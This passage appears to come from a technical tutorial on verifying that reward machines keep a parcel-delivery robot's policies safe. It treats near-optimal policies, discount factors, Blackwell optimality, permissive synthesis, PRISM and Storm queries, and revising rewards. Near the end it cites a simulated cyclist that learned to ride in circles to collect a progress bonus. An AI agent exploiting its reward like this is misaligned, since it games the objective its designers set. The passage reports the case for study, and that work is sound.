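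A graph search finds δ. It starts with the pruned MDP, where all gaps are 0, and puts the deleted actions back one at a time, smallest gap first, until a run can reach a state where the monitor is in "broken". The gap of the last action put back is δ. A shortest-path algorithm can improve on this by treating each gap as a distance and finding the smallest total on any path to a violation. If the robot has to turn off the road, which has a gap of 0.3, and then drive round a barrier, which has a gap of 0.2, δ is 0.3 but the total is 0.5. The total can replace δ in the bound because every violating run accumulates at least this total.

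If every optimal policy keeps the invariant, δ is positive, because any run that reaches a violation must use an action with a positive gap, and the finite product has a smallest positive gap. Under total reward, the violation probability of near-optimal policies therefore shrinks to 0 as ε does, though δ may be very small. Under discounting, a gap late in the run counts for less, so the bound can fail for late violations.

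### Violations while the agent is still learning

The identity also applies to a whole training run. A learner's regret is the reward it loses over all its trials compared with an optimal policy. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) prove in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* that expected regret is the sum, over every action in every state, of the action's gap times the expected number of times the learner takes it. This holds for any learning algorithm. The expected number of trials with a violation is therefore at most the expected regret divided by δ.

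With b = 1, each trip by the short route adds 0.1 to the regret and 0.1 to the expected number of violations. A learner with an expected regret of 5 has therefore entered the zone five times on average. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret of one standard algorithm grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so violations become rarer as training goes on. But their regret bound contains a term for each suboptimal action that is inversely proportional to its gap. When the gap is small, the learner may therefore need more trials to tell the routes apart, and each unit of regret also allows more violations.

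### The exact test

For the parcel robot, the bound ε/δ is ten times too high. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, it gives 0.1, but the true maximum is 0.01. The bound counts every trip by the short route as a violation, although nine out of ten such trips avoid the zone.

To get the exact figure, take the multi-objective query that finds the most dangerous optimal policy and lower its reward bound from V* to V* − ε. The linear program that counts visits can still answer it. For ε = 0.05, the bound is 9.95 and the answer is 0.05. A robot that takes the short route with probability λ loses 0.1λ in reward and breaks the invariant with probability 0.1λ. An allowance of ε therefore permits λ up to 10ε, and the highest violation probability is min(0.1, ε):

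| ε | Highest chance of the short route | Highest violation probability | Same, deterministic policies only | Bound ε/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Requiring a policy to be deterministic is not a reliable way to keep it safe. A deterministic robot that always takes the same route stays safe for every ε below 0.1. But a robot that takes the short route only in the rain is also deterministic, and it loses just 0.005 while breaking the invariant with probability 0.005. Its route is random because the weather is, and most environments have plenty of chance events that a policy could use in the same way.

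As ε grows, the highest violation probability can rise steeply and then level off, but its rise never speeds up, because an agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies, which averages their losses and their risks. If all the optimal policies are safe, halving ε cuts the highest violation probability by at most half. A designer who wants a tenfold reduction in risk may need to bring the agent ten times closer to the optimum.

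### The largest tolerable ε

A designer may prefer to fix a tolerable violation probability β and ask how far from optimal a policy may be. One query is enough to find out. Maximise the reward over all policies whose violation probability is at least β, and subtract the result from V*. For b = 1 and β = 0.01, the query is

```
multi(R{"pay"}max=? [ C ], P>=0.01 [ F "violated" ])
```

The answer to the query is 9.99, so the largest tolerable ε is 0.01. Any policy with a violation probability above β loses more than 0.01. If the query has no solution, no policy has a violation probability as high as β, and every ε is tolerable.

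The tolerance β has to be above 0 because, once randomised policies are included, no positive ε guarantees a violation probability of exactly 0 unless no policy can break the invariant. If, with probability one in a million, the robot follows a policy that can break the invariant, and otherwise follows an optimal one, its expected loss is a millionth of the unsafe policy's loss, but its violation probability is still positive.

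The largest tolerable ε can distinguish machines that all pass the check on optimal policies. For the parcel robot, the gap of the short route is 1 − 0.9b as long as b is below 10/9:

| Bonus b | Gap of the short route | Largest ε for a violation probability of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

V* is 10 in all four cases, and the long route is the only optimal one. But with b = 1.1, a robot that takes the short route on every trip still earns 99.9% of the maximum. The revision removes nearly all of the safety margin without changing the verdict, so it makes sense to report the largest tolerable ε with the verdict. Some reward design methods, including that of Banihashem and colleagues, build in such a margin.

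Turner doubts that results about ε-optimal policies matter much in practice, because they may hold only for extremely small ε. That objection has some force when b = 1.1. But the tolerable loss when b = 0 is 1% of the maximum reward, and a well-trained agent could plausibly stay within that on a task this small.

### Why a looser pruning rule fails

If the pruned MDP is adapted to keep every action whose gap is at most ε, the highest violation probability, computed as before, can be higher or lower than the true maximum over near-optimal policies.

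With b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the rule deletes the short route, whose gap is 0.1, and gives a violation probability of 0. But a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes loses only 0.05 and has a violation probability of 0.05. The rule misses policies that only rarely take an action it deletes.

The pruning also keeps policies that are far from optimal. If the robot passes ten crossroads and can take a detour that loses 0.05 at each, all ten detours survive the pruning. A robot that takes them all loses 0.5, ten times the allowance. If the closed zone lies beyond the last detour, the check gives 1 as the maximum probability of reaching it, although an ε-optimal policy reaches it with probability at most 0.1.

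### Policies that leave a choice

Small losses add up in the same way when a person chooses among recommended actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wrote with doctors in mind, who may want to choose between treatments that a computer considers about equally good. Their policies, which others have since called set-valued policies, assign each state a set of allowed actions. The value of such a policy is what the worst allowed choices would earn. One can compute it by negating all rewards, restricting the model to the allowed actions and solving it as an ordinary MDP. They call the policy ε-optimal if the worst choices still earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum from every state.

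They give a simple rule for choosing the sets, which they call conservative. The rule allows an action if taking it now, and earning only 1 − ε of the optimum from then on, still yields at least 1 − ε of the optimum from the current state. If ε is instead an absolute amount of reward, the corresponding rule allows an action when its gap is at most (1 − γ)ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.001. With γ = 1, the limit is 0 and the rule produces the pruned MDP.

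Allowing more actions involves trade-offs between states. Suppose the robot passes two crossroads, each with a detour that reduces its return by 0.06, and may lose at most 0.1 in total. The designer can allow either detour, but allowing both would let the robot lose 0.12. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two sets of actions are each acceptable but their union is not. So no single list of allowed actions describes all ε-optimal policies, and checking one list can't replace the exact test. Both of their algorithms search for the list with the most actions, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

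### Sets of actions that guarantee safety

Permissive controller synthesis uses the same kind of sets, but the guarantee can apply directly to safety. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for finding allowed actions such that every policy choosing among them meets a given bound on an expected reward or on the probability of reaching certain states. With the monitor in the model, a designer can therefore require that no permitted policy breaks the invariant with probability above 0.05. The method also works for stochastic games.

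To keep the sets as large as possible, the designer assigns each action a penalty for forbidding it, and the program minimises the total. Dräger and colleagues prove that this minimisation is NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem, and use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They also show that choosing the sets at random can permit more. If the limit for the parcel robot is 0.05, a fixed set can contain only the long route, but a controller could toss a fair coin each morning and allow both routes on heads and only the long one on tails. Even a robot that takes the short route whenever it is allowed would then violate the invariant with probability 0.05.

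*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the method to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. The guarantee holds for all probabilities in those intervals and for every deterministic memoryless policy that chooses from the sets. On four groups of test models, the sets kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the available choices, while a single policy used between 24% and 50%. The number of states is a poor guide to the running time. The largest model, with about 113,000 states, took 3 seconds, while a vehicle model with 567 states took 43 minutes.

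A violation bound in a known MDP can leave out randomised policies when the restriction is a separate set of allowed actions for each state. The most dangerous permitted policy can then take the most dangerous allowed action in every state. ε-optimality instead limits the total loss, so randomising can make the robot more dangerous. It can stay within ε by rarely taking an action that would lose too much if taken every time.

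Permissive synthesis with a violation bound doesn't use the reward machine. For the parcel robot, a bound below 0.1 allows only the long route, whatever the bonus. This protects the robot only if something enforces the sets of allowed actions while it runs, and Huynh and colleagues suggest using these sets as safety filters for learned controllers. Without such a filter, the robot can still take the short route, and how often it does depends on the reward.

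### A guarantee on reward under many models

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, return to near-optimality but consider a family of plausible models. The sets of allowed actions are the same in every model. Any policy that chooses from these sets must come within a fixed amount of the best reward possible in each model.

In a single model, the largest loss ρ(x) from state x satisfies

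ρ(x) = max [gap(x, a) + γ Σ P(x, a, x′) · ρ(x′)],

where the maximum runs over the allowed actions a and the sum over the next states x′. The worst choice loses its own gap now and whatever the worst later choices lose. Song and Marrero prove that randomising or remembering the past cannot increase this loss.

The guarantee is much harder to check for many models. When each reward and each transition probability has its own interval, Song and Marrero turn the check into a search for a counterexample. The unknowns are a model's rewards and transition probabilities, the values of its optimal policy, and the values of the worst allowed policy. They must satisfy the Bellman equations for both policies, and the two policies' values must differ by more than the limit in some state. The sets fail exactly when this system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

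Testing only the extreme transition probabilities can miss the largest loss. In a three-state example, the largest loss at the extremes is about 1.43, but a model in between gives about 1.63. Song and Marrero prove that finding a violating model is NP-hard, even if the rewards are known and each set contains only one action. Finding the sets with the highest weighted number of actions is NP-hard even for a single known model. They therefore compute upper bounds on the loss and add an action only if the bound stays within the limit.

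Their main application is treating high blood pressure. The models describe American adults aged 40 to 60 over ten years, with uncertain forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol. The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count years of life weighted by health, and the loss limit is 0.03 QALYs, or about eleven days in full health. More than one treatment was admissible at some point for 32.0 million adults, and the method certified a plan with a choice of treatments for 93.6% of them.

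Song and Marrero also built plans with the same limit from the central forecast alone. These plans met the limit under all forecasts for only 0.2% of adults. For the plans that failed, the largest loss found in a sample of 27 forecasts had a median of 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit. This contrast is partly due to the construction, which keeps adding treatments as long as the limit holds and so leaves little slack for a different forecast. Even so, a set of actions that is near-optimal in one model can be far from optimal in another plausible model.

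Song and Marrero call a policy "safe" when its expected loss of reward stays within the limit. Their certificates do not bound the probability of any particular event. For the parcel robot with b = 1 and a loss limit of 0.1, a set containing both routes passes their test, so the robot may take the short route every day and enter the closed zone in one run out of ten.

To also bound violations, the designer must add the invariant's monitor to the model and compute the highest violation probability over all policies that choose from the sets. In a single known model, this takes one ordinary query on the product, restricted to the allowed actions. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the maximum must also cover all plausible models. The constraints of Huynh and colleagues do this for interval probabilities. Under total reward, the designer can instead bound the violation probability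 by dividing the certified loss by δ, if every violating run includes an action with a gap of at least δ in every plausible model.

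## Can the discount factor decide whether the optimal policy is safe?

For the parcel robot, it can. The verdicts so far rest on total reward, but most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted reward, which favours the short route because the robot arrives two steps earlier. If the first step is step 0, the long route earns 10 at step 3 and the short route earns 0.9(10 + b) on average at step 1. The long route is better when

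10γ³ > 0.9(10 + b)γ, or equivalently γ² > 0.09(10 + b).

The robot therefore prefers the safe route only if γ is above √0.9 ≈ 0.949 under the original machine (b = 0), or above √0.99 ≈ 0.995 with b = 1. This revision passes a check on total reward, but a learner with γ = 0.99 values the short route at 9.80 and the long, safe route at 9.70, so its optimal policy enters the closed zone in one run out of ten.

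| Bonus b | Long route optimal for γ above | p_max at γ = 0.9 | p_max at γ = 0.99 | p_max at γ = 0.999 | p_max for total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9995 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10/9 | never | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | never | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The person who sets γ may not be thinking about safety. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in some applications γ is only a technical parameter that helps the algorithm converge or makes its estimates less noisy.

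The discount factor also applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step is. Suppose an engineer makes the robot's controller act ten times as often and leaves γ at 0.99. The long route now takes 40 steps and the short one 20, and the original machine's threshold rises from 0.949 to 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.995. The optimal policy becomes unsafe even though the rewards and the map are unchanged. To keep the old preferences, the engineer would have to raise γ to 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.999.

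A low discount factor can also make the optimal policy safer. If the safe route earned 10 and the dangerous route were two steps longer but earned 10.8 on average, the robot would take the dangerous route only for γ above √(10/10.8) ≈ 0.962. A check on total reward would therefore reject a machine that is safe for a learner with γ = 0.95. So neither a high nor a low γ is the cautious choice for a check.

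### Why the optimal policy changes only finitely often

In a finite MDP, the set of optimal policies changes at only finitely many discount factors γ between 0 and 1, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, suppose the robot stands next to the customer and each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.6. Its value V satisfies V = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4γV, so V = 6/(1 − 0.4γ).

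The same holds for every deterministic memoryless policy on the product. If P is the matrix of its transition probabilities and r the vector of its average rewards, its values solve the linear system (I − γP)V = r. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants, both polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is 0 either for every γ or for only finitely many. Since a finite product has finitely many such policies, their order can change at only finitely many discount factors.

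These values of γ divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. Within an interval, the same actions have gap 0, so the pruned MDP and p_max stay the same. At a boundary, every policy that is optimal in either neighboring interval is also optimal, so p_max is at least as high as in either interval. The original parcel machine has one boundary, at γ = √0.9, where p_max is 0.1.

Other machines can have many boundaries. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen points between 0 and 1, some MDP has two policies that alternate as the optimal policy, switching at exactly those points. One policy earns 1 immediately. The other passes through a chain of states, and its discounted sum of rewards is a polynomial in γ that crosses 1 at each chosen point. With boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, tests at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 would find the same optimal policy and miss the other,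 which is optimal between 0.2 and 0.4.

Such a chain needs both positive and negative rewards. For two routes of limited length, Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the better route can change as the discount factor varies. The limit is the number of sign changes in the step-by-step differences between the routes' expected rewards. In the parcel example, the short route has the higher expected reward at step 1 and the long route has it at step 3, so the sign changes once and there is at most one boundary.

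Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, also describe this division into finitely many intervals, and explain why the argument fails for a risk-averse agent. Their agent maximises (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)] instead of the expected value of the discounted sum S, and a negative θ penalises variation in the reward. At step n, discounting shrinks the effective θ to θγⁿ. The agent therefore becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on, and its best action in the same state can depend on how many steps have passed. The optimal policy may then need to count steps, so comparing finitely many memoryless policies is no longer enough. For a safety check, this means an agent that avoids a gamble at the start of a run may accept the same gamble later.

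### Blackwell optimality

The last interval ends at 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. The Blackwell threshold is the discount factor above which any policy that is optimal for one discount factor is also optimal for all larger ones. For the parcel robot with b = 1, the long route is the only Blackwell-optimal policy and the threshold is √0.99.

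Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that the threshold can be higher than the discount factor from which one particular policy stays optimal. In their example, three actions have the values 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal up to γ = 1/4, has a lower value than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. But the third action ties with it at γ = 3/4, so the threshold is 3/4. If the third action led through a closed zone and the first did not, p_max would be positive at exactly 3/4 and 0 just below and just above it.

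A designer can use the threshold to determine when a check on total reward also covers discounted learners. If all total rewards are finite, each policy's discounted reward approaches its total reward as γ approaches 1, so every Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal for total reward. A machine with p_max = 0 for total reward is therefore safe at every discount factor above the threshold.

The converse fails because discounting breaks ties. At b = 10/9 both routes are optimal for total reward, but for every γ between 0 and 1 the short route is strictly better. So even though p_min = 0, the learner would not settle on the safe route at any of these discount factors.

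### How close to 1 is close enough?

If one could bound the Blackwell threshold in advance, a single check near 1 would cover the whole last interval. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound for any finite MDP with rational numbers. They write the difference between two policies' values as a polynomial that has 1 as a root, and the threshold is at most the largest root below 1 of any of these polynomials. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together, so the threshold must keep a certain distance from 1. They prove that it is below 1 − η, where

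η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| · R · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

Here |S| is the number of states, m is a common denominator of all probabilities and rewards, and R is the largest numerator of a reward. The parcel robot's product with b = 1 has 8 states, m = 10 and R = 100, so η is about 10⁻³⁷². The actual distance between the threshold and 1 is 0.005.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improve this enormously. They need to compare only policies that differ in a single state, because a policy is optimal exactly when no such change improves it. This gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. They state the result for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. At the Blackwell threshold,

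ρ ≥ 1 / (4W · M^(n−1) · C),

where n is the number of states, M the common denominator of the probabilities, W the largest reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, and C the binomial coefficient "n + 1 choose ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋". For the parcel robot, n = 8, M = 10, W = 100 and C = 126, so the threshold is at least about 2 · 10⁻¹² away from 1.

A program can work with a discount factor of 1 − 2 · 10⁻¹², but the bound on 1 − γ shrinks exponentially with the number of states. For a model the size of the full Orchard game, with 22,469 states and a six-sided die, the bound is about 10⁻²⁴²⁴⁶. Ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent values between roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming would still take polynomial time in theory, since the number of digits grows only polynomially, but every calculation would need thousands of digits. The known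 running-time bounds for policy iteration grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) or faster.

A better proof could not remove most of this difficulty, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct MDPs with n states in which the threshold's interest rate is at most 1/((2W − 1)M^(n−1)). This matches their general bound in its dependence on M. Their example uses costs, but it can also be read as a safety problem with rewards. An agent can stay idle and earn nothing, or repeatedly take a risk and earn 2W − 1 each time. If n − 1 mishaps happen in a row, each with probability 1/M, the agent enters a state where it receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. With n = 8, M = 10 and W = 1, only an agent with a discount factor within about 10⁻⁷ of 1 stays idle. An agent with γ = 0.999999 keeps taking the risk and eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1.

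The factor M^(n−1) comes from randomness, but Allamigeon and colleagues also show that in deterministic MDPs, the threshold's distance to 1 can still shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n.

### Checking at the training factor

The practical answer is to run the check with the discount factor that the learner will use. Pruning is exact under discounting, so the procedure needs only one change, which is to discount the reward when computing the values and the gaps. In PRISM, the first query for γ = 0.99 is

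```
R{"pay"}max=? [ C{discount=0.99} ]
```

With b = 1, the answer is 9.801. In the depot, "short" has gap 0 and "long" has gap 0.098, so the pruned MDP keeps only the short route. The query for the highest violation probability in the pruned MDP stays undiscounted, because a violation at step 1,000 matters as much as one at step 1. The query returns 0.1, so the revision fails for this learner.

Teams often change γ while tuning a learner, so it helps to know which values of γ leave the verdict unchanged. To find them, the program fixes a policy that is optimal at the training factor and computes the gap of each action as a function of γ. The policy remains optimal until one of these gaps turns negative. In the example, the gap of "long" is 9.9γ − 10γ³, which reaches 0 at γ = √0.99, so the verdict holds for every γ from just above 0 to about 0.995. Beyond that point, the program repeats the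 procedure with the new optimal policy, and it finishes after finitely many intervals. It needs only one function per state and action, not one per policy, because a policy is optimal exactly when no change in a single state improves it.

Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an older algorithm, a version of the simplex method from linear programming, that divides the entire range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into intervals with a constant optimal policy. It always finishes, but nobody has proved a bound on its running time, and they knew of no implementation. For a small product, a computer algebra system can find the roots directly. For a large one, a designer may have to check only a grid of discount factors around the training value, which can miss a narrow interval.

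### Violations that come late

In a task that never ends, discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless. If each step earns between 0 and Rmax, all the rewards from step T onwards add up to at most

γ^T · Rmax / (1 − γ).

Once this is no more than ε, a policy that has been optimal up to then can do anything and still be ε-optimal. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and ε = 1, that happens after 459 steps. The highest possible discounted reward here is 100, so ε = 1 allows a loss of at most 1%. A robot that acts once a second would be free to drive into the closed zone after less than eight minutes. Reducing ε to 0.1 only postpones this to step 688.

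The bound from the previous section, by which near-optimal policies break the invariant with probability at most ε/δ, therefore fails here. If the zone stays within reach, an ε-optimal policy can be certain to enter it, however small ε is and even if every optimal policy is safe. A weaker bound does hold. A run that breaks the invariant within the first T steps includes an action with a gap of at least δ by then, and this action adds at least γ^(T−1) · δ to the discounted sum of gaps. Hence

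probability of a violation within the first T steps ≤ ε / (γ^(T−1) · δ).

With γ = 0.99, discounting makes the bound 2.7 times weaker at T = 100 and about 23,000 times weaker at T = 1,000, so the bound gives little information about a long deployment unless ε is tiny.

An optimal policy can also lead to a late violation if the decision that causes it comes early. Suppose the robot can spend its first step servicing its brakes, which earns nothing, or skip the service and earn 1. If it skips the service, its brakes are certain to fail at step 459, when it rolls into the closed zone and the machine stops rewarding it. With γ = 0.99, the rewards it forgoes are worth at most 0.992 at the start, less than the 1 it earns by skipping, so the optimal policy skips the service. Withholding all later reward is the strongest penalty that a machine without negative rewards can impose, and it is too weak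 here even though the violation is certain. Unlike the parcel robot's gamble, this example involves no randomness.

### Discounting as random stopping

PRISM lacked discounted rewards for a long time. In 2022, a user was still asking which parts of the code to change to get them, in a forum thread called *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*. A tempting workaround is to make the run stop with probability 1 − γ after every step. The robot then collects the reward at step t only if the run has not stopped after any of the t earlier steps, which has probability γ^t, so the expected total reward in the new model equals the expected discounted reward in the old one.

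Computing the violation probability in the same model gives too low a figure, because the model leaves out every violation after the stop. For the parcel robot's short route the error is small, since the robot reaches the zone at step 1 and the result is 0.099 instead of 0.1. But if a robot is certain to enter the zone at step 459, the model with γ = 0.99 gives a violation probability of about 0.01, and if the certain violation comes at step 1,000, it gives about 0.00004.

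A violation probability of exactly 0 is still reliable, because any violation that can happen has a positive chance of happening before the stop. The workaround can therefore show that every optimal policy satisfies the invariant, but it understates the risk if one of them does not.

The same problem affects the linear program that counts visits, because discounting gives a visit at step t weight γ^t. The discounted counts give the right discounted reward, but a safety constraint based on them discounts violations too. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) solves this by using discounted counts, y, to measure the reward and undiscounted counts, x, to measure whether the run satisfies a requirement in temporal logic.

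Both sets must describe the same policy. In every state s that the robot visits, this means that each action a has the same share of the visits in both:

x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′) = y(s, a) / Σ y(s, a′).

This equation is not linear, so a linear program cannot include it. Kalagarla and colleagues restrict the search to deterministic policies and add a binary variable for each action in each state. At most one of these variables per state may be 1, and where a variable is 0, both counts for that action must be 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which can take much longer to solve than an ordinary linear program.

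The method finds the best discounted reward among deterministic policies that meet the requirement with probability 1. For a plain safety invariant, deleting the unsafe actions and maximising discounted reward over the rest gives the same answer with less effort. The two sets of counts become useful when the requirement also includes goals, or when a designer replaces probability 1 with a lower bound. But the restriction to memoryless policies is a serious limitation when looking for the most dangerous ε-optimal policy, because that policy may behave well for 459 steps and then violate the invariant, which it can do only if it counts steps.

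When only the first T steps matter, a better option is to track visit counts separately for each step. Let y_t(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step t and takes action a. Discounted reward is then the sum of γ^t · r(s, a) · y_t(s, a), and the violation probability is the undiscounted sum of all first entries into states where the monitor is in "broken". Both are linear in the same unknowns, so the program needs no whole-number variables, and it covers policies that choose actions at random or depend on the step number. However, it needs T copies of the model, which means only four for the parcel robot but 10,000 for a robot on duty for 10,000 steps. The program also has to allow for the small reward that may still come after step T.

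Bookkeeping steps cause a subtler error. Kalagarla and colleagues' product contains an extra move in which only the automaton changes state. This move would discount all later rewards one extra time, so they divide those rewards by γ to correct for it. If someone added one such step to the parcel robot's long route without this correction, the threshold for b = 1 would rise from 0.9950 to 0.9967, and a learner with γ = 0.996 would fail a check that it should pass.

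### What PRISM and Storm support

PRISM has supported discounted rewards for MDPs and Markov chains since version 4.11, which replaced 4.10.1 on 9 October 2026. According to the manual, PRISM accepts a discount factor in queries for the reward up to a target, up to a time limit, or over the whole run. It multiplies the reward at step i by the i-th power of the factor, counting from 0. The whole-run form, `C`, is the right one for a reward machine because it has no target, and queries with a target give an infinite reward when a run can miss it.

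PRISM still requires non-negative rewards. Under discounting, unlike with total reward, this requirement can be met by adding a constant c to the reward of every step. This raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. The constant must also apply in the final states, where the robot stays forever.

Storm (2025) added discounted properties for Markov chains and MDPs in version 1.11.0, and the announcement of version 1.13.0 (Storm, 2026) mentions no change to them. But Storm's *Properties* page, which explains the query language, lists no discounted formula.

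This is enough to check all optimal policies, because that check uses the discounted reward first and the undiscounted violation probability afterwards. Testing near-optimal policies and computing the Pareto curve require both quantities in a single `multi` query. Neither PRISM's page on reward properties nor Storm's page on its query language describes a discounted reward inside `multi`, so a designer who wants these results for a particular γ will probably have to write the linear program by hand.

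## What does a revision change, and must everything be checked again?

A verdict applies to one reward machine at one discount factor, so it does not automatically carry over to a revised machine. For the parcel robot, repeating the whole check takes almost no computation. Repeating it becomes a burden when the product has millions of states, or when a language model generates fifty revisions in an afternoon. How much of the old result still holds depends on which part of the machine the designer changed.

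### Reward values, transitions, states and labels

Going from b = 1 to b = 2 changes only a reward value. The product's states and probabilities stay the same, so every policy has the same violation probability as before, and the same policies are safe. V and the action gaps change, so the model checker has to compute V, prune and maximise again, though it can start policy iteration from the old optimal policy.

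Redirecting a transition changes the product. Suppose a designer lets a robot that has crossed the zone return from "dead" to "late", so that it can still earn 10 for the delivery. A policy that picks actions based on the run so far keeps its violation probability, since the roads and the zone haven't moved. But the designer has to repeat the consistency check, because the machine's transitions define what counts as completing the task.

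The speed bonus needed new machine states because "under way" had to be split by the number of steps. Splitting a state has no effect by itself. If the new machine states give the same rewards as the original, each new product state has the same V as the old one it came from.

Changing the labels can change the task even if the machine stays the same, so such a change is easy to overlook. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* defines a labelled reward machine as the machine together with its labelling function, and a designer should compare revisions in that form. Suppose the robot's zone detector gets worse and misses a fraction m of all entries. After a missed entry, the reward machine keeps counting until it reaches "late" and gives 10 for the delivery, so the short route earns 9 + 0.9b + m. With b = 1, this exceeds 10 when the detector misses more than one entry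 in ten.

If the safety monitor uses the same labels as the reward machine, changing the labelling function also changes the invariant, so every earlier violation probability was computed for a different rule. The monitor should therefore have its own labels, which stay fixed when the reward is revised.

| What the designer changes | What stays valid | What needs computing again |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values | Product, violation probability of every policy, consistency | V, gaps, pruned MDP, p_max |
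| Transitions or states of the machine | Violation probability of every policy on runs | Product, consistency and all of the above |
| Labels that only the reward machine reads | The same | The same |
| Labels that the monitor reads | Transition probabilities of the environment | Everything else |

Two machines with different states are still easy to compare if both run in one model with states (s, u, u′, q), where u is the old machine's state and u′ is the new one's. Each machine reads its own labels and gives its own reward. In this joint product, every revision that does not change the invariant changes only the reward values.

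### How far can a revision move the optimum?

Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the old machine and J′(π) its expected reward under the new one, and suppose that the two never differ by more than β. If π* is optimal under the old machine and π′ under the new one, then

J(π′) ≥ J′(π′) − β ≥ J′(π*) − β ≥ J(π*) − 2β.

Every policy optimal under the new machine is therefore 2β-optimal under the old one. If the revision only adds reward, and never more than b, the last step adds no loss and π′ is b-optimal. In general, the loss is at most the width of the range in which J′(π) − J(π) can lie. If an old check covered all policies within some margin of optimal, it therefore also covers every revision whose loss is within that margin, including future ones.

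Under the original parcel machine, the short route loses 1, so every deterministic policy that loses less than 1 takes the long route. The speed bonus adds at most b to a run. The old check therefore shows that every bonus below 1 is safe, although the true limit is 10/9. The check can leave out randomised policies because the most dangerous optimal policy of the new machine can always be chosen to be deterministic and memoryless on the new product.

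The bound becomes much weaker if the robot can see the weather. Under the original machine, the deterministic robot that takes the short route only in the rain loses just 0.05 on average, so the old check now clears only bonuses below 0.05. The solution is to apply the bound in every product state, not just at the start. Let M(x) and m(x) be the most and the least that any policy can gain from the revision from state x onwards. If action a is optimal in x under the new machine, the same three steps show that its gap under the old machine satisfies

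gap(x, a) ≤ M(x) − m(x).

The model checker removes every action that breaks this inequality and computes the highest violation probability using the remaining actions. If the result is 0, the new machine passes. This rule is sound because a policy that is optimal under the new machine never takes an action that is suboptimal under it. A similar rule failed for near-optimal policies because they can occasionally take an action that loses a lot of reward.

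In the depot, M is 0.9b and m is 0, whatever the weather, so the short route is ruled out for every b below 10/9. The bound is exact here because there are only two routes. Computing M and m for a single revision takes about as much work as a new check. It is worthwhile when the designer can read M and m off the reward machine, or when one calculation covers every size of bonus.

Some care is needed in using the bound:

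- Small revisions add up. Three increases of 0.5 each look harmless, but together they make b = 1.5, which is unsafe. The comparison has to be with the last machine that passed a full check.
- The discount factor has to be the same in both checks. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.95 already makes the short route optimal, although the check on total reward clears it.
- Multiplying all rewards by 10 changes no optimal policy, but the bound treats it as a huge revision. The designer should undo any common factor first.

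### Revisions that cancel out

Designers often add rewards for partial progress, because an agent that earns nothing until the end of a task learns slowly. But these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at its destination. If every move towards the destination earns an extra 3 and moving away carries no extra penalty, going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, and the bicycle does best by circling forever. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres for this reason.

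Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards each step with the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. For a reward machine, Φ can depend on the machine's state alone:

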